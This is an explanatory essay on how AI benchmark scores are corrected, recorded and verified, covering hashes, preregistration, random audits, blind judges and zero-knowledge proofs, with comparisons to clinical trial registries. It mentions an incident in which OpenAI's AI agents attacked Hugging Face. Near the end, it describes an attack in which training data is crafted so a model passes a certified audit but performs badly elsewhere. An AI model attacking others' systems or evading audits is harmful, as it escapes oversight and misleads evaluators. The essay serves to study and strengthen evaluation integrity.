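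The announcement doesn't explain every later difference. The March version of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, has Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In a later version, Opus leads with 0.50%, followed by Gemini with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. Both versions describe these as the scores at release. The two new scoring rules can raise a score but not lower it, so something else must have changed for GPT-5.4. It could be the games, because the changelog also lists new versions of 15 public games without giving reasons, and the private games used for the official scores may have changed too. It could also be new test runs. Readers can see the discrepancy because the preprint server keeps every version of the paper.

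Epoch AI had the most to correct. It had estimated from a sample that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained errors. On 11 May 2026, it warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow after a human review. In the new version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43. The changelog gives these counts for each part and links to the old version.

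The May warning was valuable in itself, because for a month anyone who used the old scores could see that they were unreliable. The version number was also useful later, when OpenAI's launch post labeled its mathematics scores "v2", so readers knew not to compare them with results on the original 50 problems.

### What a correction notice should contain

None of the three announcements is complete, but together they cover most of what a reader needs.

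| | METR | ARC Prize | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The curve fitting | Two scoring rules and 15 games | 135 problems corrected, 12 removed |
| Reason | Explained in detail after 17 days | Given for the rules, not for the games | Errors found in a review |
| Effect on scores | Given, with a chart for all models | Given as an average | Not in the changelog |
| Earlier version | Old values in a chart | Old identifiers of the games | Linked |

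For the 500-item test, a notice could be as short as this:

```
Correction, 14 May. Score on example-500: was 82.4%, now 82.6%.
Cause: the grader rejected 4.50 where the key has 4.5.
Scope: item 137 only. We re-graded all 500 stored transcripts.
       We did not run the model again.
Other models: re-graded in the same way; no scores changed.
Old record: manifest 1, SHA-256 <hash>
New record: manifest 2, SHA-256 <hash>
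```

The old figure belongs in the notice because people will still find it in papers and articles. OpenAI's post would have caused much less confusion if it had kept the first hallucination rate next to the second.

The notice should also say whether the evaluator ran the model again. Re-grading stored transcripts with a fixed program gives the same result each time, but a new run can give a different score by chance, and an evaluator who repeats it often enough will eventually get a better one. If the evaluator did run the model again, the notice should say how many times and why they chose the run they published.

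The line about other models guards against selective correction, in which an evaluator fixes a grading error for its own model but leaves the same error in a competitor's score. METR's chart covers all its models, so readers can see that the mistake raised some horizons and lowered others.

Chen told Forlini that companies should report what changed in an assessment when they revise its score. PsyPost's *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* reports that Freilich and Kesselheim want agencies to record what changed, when and why. It also reports that routine spot checks against archived copies can reveal unexpected alterations. A change notice and a spot check work best together, because readers can use the archived copy to test whether the notice is complete.

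### False alarms from page hashes

Checking pages by hand takes time, so some monitors save a page regularly, hash it and report any change. Most web pages contain menus, dates and links unrelated to the evaluation, and an edit to any of these can change the hash.

ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded such a case on OpenAI's page for the GPT-5.5 system card. The page's SHA-256 hash began with 4021f6a8 on 2 September and with c14134c4 two days later. ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed links to two publications, one about the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. It also reported that the new version put less emphasis on past security incidents.

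The text that ConductAtlas saved contradicts this. The page ends with a "Keep reading" list of OpenAI's three latest articles in that series:

| 2 September | 4 September |
|---|---|
| Path to Astra | Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra |
| The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead | Path to Astra |
| Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models | The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead |

OpenAI had published a new article, so the others moved down one place and the oldest dropped off. The article about Hugging Face was still there.

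The mistake probably came from the way the software divides text into sentences. In the first version, a standard message about video playback ended with a full stop just before the Hugging Face link, so the link began a new sentence. The second version lacked that message, so the whole list became part of the previous sentence. The software then counted the old sentence as removed, and the summary treated everything in it as gone. ConductAtlas rated the change as low severity, but someone who read only the summary could have accused OpenAI of hiding an embarrassing incident.

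The same hash can also miss a real change, because the system card is a separate document linked from the page. OpenAI could replace that document at the same address without changing the page or its hash. A monitor should therefore download and hash the linked files as well.

To reduce false alarms, a monitor can extract the results table and the main text and hash those separately. It should still keep the complete page, because a site redesign may break the extraction. Before reporting an edit, someone should compare the old and new text to see whether the difference affects a score, a setting or a claim about the test.

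The reader should also find out who runs the monitor. ConductAtlas's page about the system card names no operator, and it advertises what appears to be a paid watch service, advising readers to follow a document before it changes again. A company that sells alerts benefits when changes seem important. Its captures may still be accurate, and here they were good enough to correct ConductAtlas's own summary, but a reader can't easily judge the reliability of an organisation without knowing who runs it.

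An archive is a better witness if its operator is identifiable and has no stake in the score, particularly if readers can download the original captures. For a serious accusation, readers should look for a second capture from an unrelated archive, since even an established archive may be unreliable. The operator of archive.today, for example, altered saved pages.

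## What a valid date and a matching hash do not prove

Suppose a reader checks the 500-item test and every hash matches, the timestamp is valid and the item scores add up to 82.4%. Then the evaluator has not changed these files since the date of the timestamp, but the score may still be misleading. The answer key may have been wrong from the start, the evaluator may have left out worse runs, or the questions may be a poor sample of the work people want the model to do.

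### A faithful record of a wrong score

In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) cite a comparison of two models on GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on a version that researchers had cleaned up. A hash of the original set would have matched all along, even though errors in the problem set hid this difference.

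In the other case, researchers wrote a new set of similar problems, and the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13%. Contamination had probably raised those models' scores on the original set.

Cryptographic records could do harm if readers mistake a recorded score for a verified one. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two fields can help each other, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain the difference using oracles, which fetch outside data for blockchains and similar systems. An oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. Similarly, a log can show that a score came from a particular evaluator, but not that the score is right. Allen and colleagues add that a trustworthy source is often good evidence that the data is right. This is less reassuring when the source is a company reporting on its own product.

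A valid date and a matching hash don't prove that a score is right, but a fixed record is still useful when the score is wrong. If a researcher finds in 2028 that the answer key was wrong on item 137, the evaluator can't replace the key and claim that it was always right. The researcher can re-grade the old transcripts and show how much the error affected the score.

For most AI results, though, nobody has carried out that later check. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases.

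### The best of ten runs

An evaluator can also mislead readers using only genuine records. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%. The evaluator runs it ten times on 500 items, timestamps every run and publishes only the best one. If the runs are independent and the model has an 80% chance on every item, the expected result is:

```
average run          500 x 0.8                     = 400 items   = 80.0%
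standard deviation   sqrt(500 x 0.8 x 0.2)         = 8.94 items
best of ten runs     400 + 1.54 x 8.94             = 413.8 items = 82.8%
```

The factor 1.54 is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean. A single run would reach 82.4% about one time in ten, but the best of ten runs would reach it nearly two times in three. Every hash for the published run matches and every date is valid, even if that run was chosen as the best of ten.

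The gain is usually smaller when the evaluator repeats the same items, because a model tends to get the same easy ones right each time. Suppose it always solves 350 items, never solves 50 and has an even chance of solving each of the other 100. Its average is still 80%, but the standard deviation is only 5 items and the expected best score in ten runs is 81.5%.

Evaluators can gain more by changing the prompt, the settings or the model between runs. Cruz and Aji cite research that found companies had tested up to 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, before publishing one. In the first example, the best of 27 runs would average 83.6%. Variants can also differ in quality, so the highest-scoring one may be a better model as well as a luckier one.

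The best protection is to register the plan, including the number of runs and how to combine them, with an outside party before the first run. If the plan defines the score as the average of ten independent runs, the score's standard deviation falls to about 0.6 percentage points, and there is no choice of which run to report.

The evaluator can also number the runs in advance and put each run's number in its manifest. A reader who receives only run 7 then knows to ask about the first six. If the evaluator records every run in a public log, a monitor can count the evaluator's commitments and list those the evaluator has not opened by an announced date. Private timestamp tokens don't allow this, because nobody else knows how many the evaluator has.

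These measures don't catch an evaluator who uses a second signing key or never logs the other nine runs. If another company serves the model, its usage records might reveal the hidden runs, but that company would have to agree to share the records.

### Registering a plan before the run

Some AI researchers already register their plans, but many provide the dates themselves. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for how a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions, comes with 15 registration documents and a hash of each. *ContextEcho* acknowledges that the hashes show only that the documents are intact. The evidence that the plans came before the data comes from the dates at the top of the documents. Two of the 15 were still unsigned drafts.

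*LuthorSQL* (2026), which describes a model that turns questions into database queries, kept its registrations in a private repository. In several experiments, the first result followed the registration within five minutes. The tests may simply have been quick, but with gaps this short, a small clock error could reverse the recorded order. The registration for one run entered the repository together with its results. The paper reports this and says that future registrations will use an outside registry.

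*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting anomalies, deposited hashes of its files with OSF at four points between 13 and 16 October 2026. The first deposit covered the plan and the last covered the final results. Anyone can check the published plan against the first hash. Between deposits, the researchers recorded changes to the plan in a private repository, so readers have to trust them about the order of those changes and which results they affected.

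The most thorough example is *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a randomized study of how models turn written theories into programs. A timestamp authority's token dates its plan 1 hour and 54 minutes before a particular value from the US government's randomness beacon. Any random choice that depended on that value must have come after the plan. The paper lists the steps for checking this without the authors' help. The plan also has three OpenTimestamps proofs, but the stored copies are still pending, so a reader has to complete them before checking them.

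A reliable date does not prove that a plan was the only one. A researcher could register one plan that predicts an improvement and another that predicts a decline, then publish whichever turned out right. A public registry that lists every plan under the researcher's name makes this easier to notice.

Reuel and colleagues list design preregistration among the things an evaluation report should cover. They leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, because their cards collect information that evaluators have already published. When a plan has to stay secret, the evaluator could register a salted hash of it with a date for revealing the plan, and link to the registration in the report.

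### Clinical trials: an outside record that few people check

Medicine has much more experience with registration. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial in a public database as a condition of publication. Each dated entry lists the trial's outcomes, the measurements that will show whether the treatment works. If researchers later promote a more favourable outcome, any reader can see the difference by comparing the paper with the registry.

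In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether this was enough. They took every trial published in five leading journals between 19 October and 30 November 2015, and compared its reported outcomes with those listed in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. They accepted changes that the paper disclosed, but sent the journal a correction letter when they found an undisclosed one.

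| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 (87%) | 23 (40%) |

The trial papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter, by which time many readers had probably lost interest.

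The journals gave reasons for not acting. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, although each comparison had taken the researchers between one and seven hours. It also said that it lacked space to report every planned outcome, but the trials it published had added an average of 2.9 undeclared outcomes each. *JAMA* considered registry errors mainly a matter for the people who run the registry. *Annals* warned readers not to rely on COMPare's assessments and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship".

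The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial, and *Annals* corrected a statement about data sharing in another. None of the other 56 trials received a formal correction.

A companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), also titled *COMPare*, analyses the replies from 20 of the research teams. Some teams defended their outcomes by citing a different version of the plan. One trial had three conflicting sets of outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol, so the team could choose between them afterwards.

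Goldacre and colleagues were judging replies to their own criticism. They also applied a strict standard, counting each time point at which a trial measured something as a separate outcome, so some of the discrepancies may have mattered little to the conclusions. But they published all their working, and the scrutiny that followed found only two errors among the 756 discrepancies.

Other studies also found that trials often changed their primary outcomes. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of 27 earlier studies, found changes in a median of 31% of trials. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers stomach and liver research, found them in 76 of 285 trials (27%). *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had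 switched primary outcomes and that none of the 23 papers mentioned the switch. Of the 101 trials, 49 had registered late.

The registries made these studies possible, since without a dated entry nobody could have shown that an outcome had changed. But they didn't ensure that anyone compared the entry with the paper before publication, and editors who learned of a difference often did nothing. AI evaluation has fewer registrations and no comparable tradition of checking them, so hashes alone are unlikely to produce better results.

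One remedy is to assign reviewers to compare manuscripts with their registrations. *Discrepancy review*, a feasibility study, tried this, and authors addressed most of the reviewers' comments. Many registrations, particularly those on OSF, were too vague for the detailed check originally planned. An AI evaluator can avoid this problem by registering the exact metric, items, grader and number of runs in a form that software can compare with the final report.

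### Drawing a random sample from a private test

Outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they are not allowed to see. The evaluator could show them, say, 50 of 500 items, but if it chooses the items itself, it can leave out the bad ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a protocol, NoCherry, in which a randomness beacon determines the choice, so that neither the evaluator nor the auditor controls it.

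1. The evaluator hashes each item with its own salt, lists the hashes and signs the list. The list also states what share of the items the evaluator will reveal and gives the number of the current beacon round, *a*.
2. The evaluator sends the list to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server records the time and rejects the list if round *a* + 2 is due within a second or has already passed.
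3. The beacon publishes the value for round *a* + 2. The beacon in the proposal, drand, publishes one every three seconds.
4. Each server uses this value and the hash of the list to calculate which items the evaluator must reveal, then returns a signed receipt.
5. The evaluator reveals those items and their salts. A reader checks the signatures, repeats the calculation and compares each item with its hash. If the evaluator withholds a selected item, it counts as a failure.

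Fixing the round in advance ensures that all the servers draw the same sample. In a test without this rule, servers that received the same list over a three-second span disagreed about the round in all 60 trials. With the rule, they agreed on all 807 submissions they accepted. Anyone with the receipts and the revealed items can still verify the draw after the servers have closed.

Suppose the evaluator altered ten of the 500 items before signing the list, and an auditor inspects a random 50. The auditor misses all ten only if every one of them is among the 450 items left out:

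```
450/500 x 449/499 x ... x 441/491 = 0.345
chance of selecting at least one  = 1 - 0.345 = about 65%
```

| Altered items among the 500 | Chance that a sample of 50 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.6% |

These figures assume that the auditor can recognise an altered item. The hashes won't reveal the changes, because the evaluator made them before computing the hashes. The auditor has to notice that a question is flawed or an answer is wrong, or compare the item with an earlier copy.

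A random sample is therefore likely to find widespread problems but miss a single changed answer. To have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of ten altered items, the auditor would need to see about 130 of the 500. Audits that large would quickly use up the secret test, and even five separate draws of 50 items from the full set would reveal about 41% of it.

The evaluator may also draw several samples and keep the best. Each change of salt gives a new list and a new sample, and the evaluator can register five such lists at once. If ten items were altered, the chance that at least one of five samples avoids them all is 88%, compared with 35% for a single sample.

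To prevent this, the reader and the evaluator agree in advance on a name for the audit and on which servers must sign. An honest server accepts only one list under each name, so two competing lists can't both collect all the receipts. The evaluator might still see an unfavourable sample, claim that a server had failed and start again under another name. The reader should therefore ask every server which list it holds under the original name, and accept a new name only if all the servers respond and none has a list under the old one. Under this rule, a genuine fault at one server can make an honest evaluator fail the audit.

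The reader still has to trust some of the parties. If any of the beacon's operators collude, they must be too few to predict its values. At least one of the required servers must record the correct time and enforce the rule about names, because if all the servers help the evaluator, they can backdate a list after the draw. Somebody must also stop the evaluator from creating new identities.

The protocol also can't show that the list is complete. An evaluator could register 500 good items and use different ones in the test. Listing the same item hashes in the run's manifest would make this harder, particularly if the auditor also sees the transcripts for the revealed items.

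Karamuk and colleagues tested the system with local servers and have not yet reported results from real use. An evaluator that can wait a day could apply the same idea with existing services. It could enter the hash of its list in a public log today and announce that a named beacon's value at noon tomorrow will select the sample. The announcement has to be public so that the evaluator can't make several and later mention only one.

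### Sealed exams and blind judges

Commitments can also show that one step in an evaluation came before another. Cruz and Aji propose an annual exam for language models, modelled on the science olympiads for school students. The organisers would collect new problems, keep even the type of problem secret, and publish a hash of the encrypted archive. Developers would submit their final models before seeing any problems. The organisers would then run every model with the same software and release the problems, code and results.

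The hash would stop the organisers from replacing a problem after seeing the scores. They should also publish a salted hash of the unencrypted archive, because some common encryption methods allow a file to be prepared so that it opens to different contents with different keys. A hash cannot show whether a committee member leaked the problems to a developer, so the proposal separates the people who write the problems from those who submit models.

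Freezing the models is harder, because a company that runs its model on its own servers could change it during the exam. Cruz and Aji propose repeating some questions to look for inconsistent answers, and reporting company-hosted models separately as having weaker assurance. Nobody has yet held such an exam.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) applies commitments to language models that grade other models. Seven models scored answers to 58 questions, first without the name of the model that wrote each answer and then with it. Some judges gave higher scores when the name was shown, mainly on political and preference questions. The evidence is weak, because on those questions only two of 18 pairings of judge and answering model showed a difference significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

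The protocol has two phases. First, the judge sends a hash of its score combined with a secret salt to a blockchain. Then the author's name becomes known, and the judge reveals the score and salt so that a program on the blockchain can compare them with the hash.

The demonstration ran on Anvil, a program that developers use to simulate an Ethereum blockchain, usually on their own computer. In the paper's output, two blocks have the same time, 19:47:15 on 11 May 2026. Whoever runs Anvil can erase the ledger and start again with different scores. The paper mentions no outside party that held a copy, so the demonstration shows that the software works but provides no independent evidence of the order of events. A public blockchain would provide that evidence, as would a log witness that signed the hashes before anyone revealed the names.

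Even then, the order of the entries wouldn't prove that the judge was blind. The operator could privately tell the judge the author's name before the judge committed to a score, or the judge could recognise the author's style, as Pardasani and Singh acknowledge. They expect their method to reduce the need for independent researchers to check companies' claims. That expectation goes too far, because a blind judge can still give a wrong answer full marks.

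### Which model produced the answers

A hash of a transcript doesn't show which model wrote it. A company could test a large, expensive model and give a cheaper one the same name. Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can link a score to a particular model without making the model public.

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's owner can't normally read or change. The processor measures what it loads there and issues a signed statement of the result, called an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for models that score grant applications. The isolated program hashes the complete input and output, obtains a timestamp from an outside authority, and signs everything with a key it creates for that session. The attestation links the key to that launch of the program. If the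 measurement covers the model's weights, a reader can connect the score to the exact model, but has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the security of its design.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. The company publishes a commitment to its model and then proves that the hidden model reaches, for example, 80% on a given set of items, without revealing anything else about the model. Generating the proof takes a lot of computing. Pardasani and Singh give about 15 minutes per response for one system, zkLLM, which would mean more than five days for 500 items.

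Both methods can show that a particular model earned its score on a particular test, but that score may be a poor guide to its performance on other data. Luck and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack on proofs of this kind. The company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, then designs training data so that a model honestly trained on it will pass the audit but behave badly elsewhere. One such model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data of the same type. All the proofs were valid, and simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the attack.

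Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification methods and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of these methods use public data sets that a company can study beforehand. To prevent the attack, the company has to commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test data, and that data has to be independent of both the model and its training data. Once the company has seen the test data, the auditor needs new data for the company's next model.
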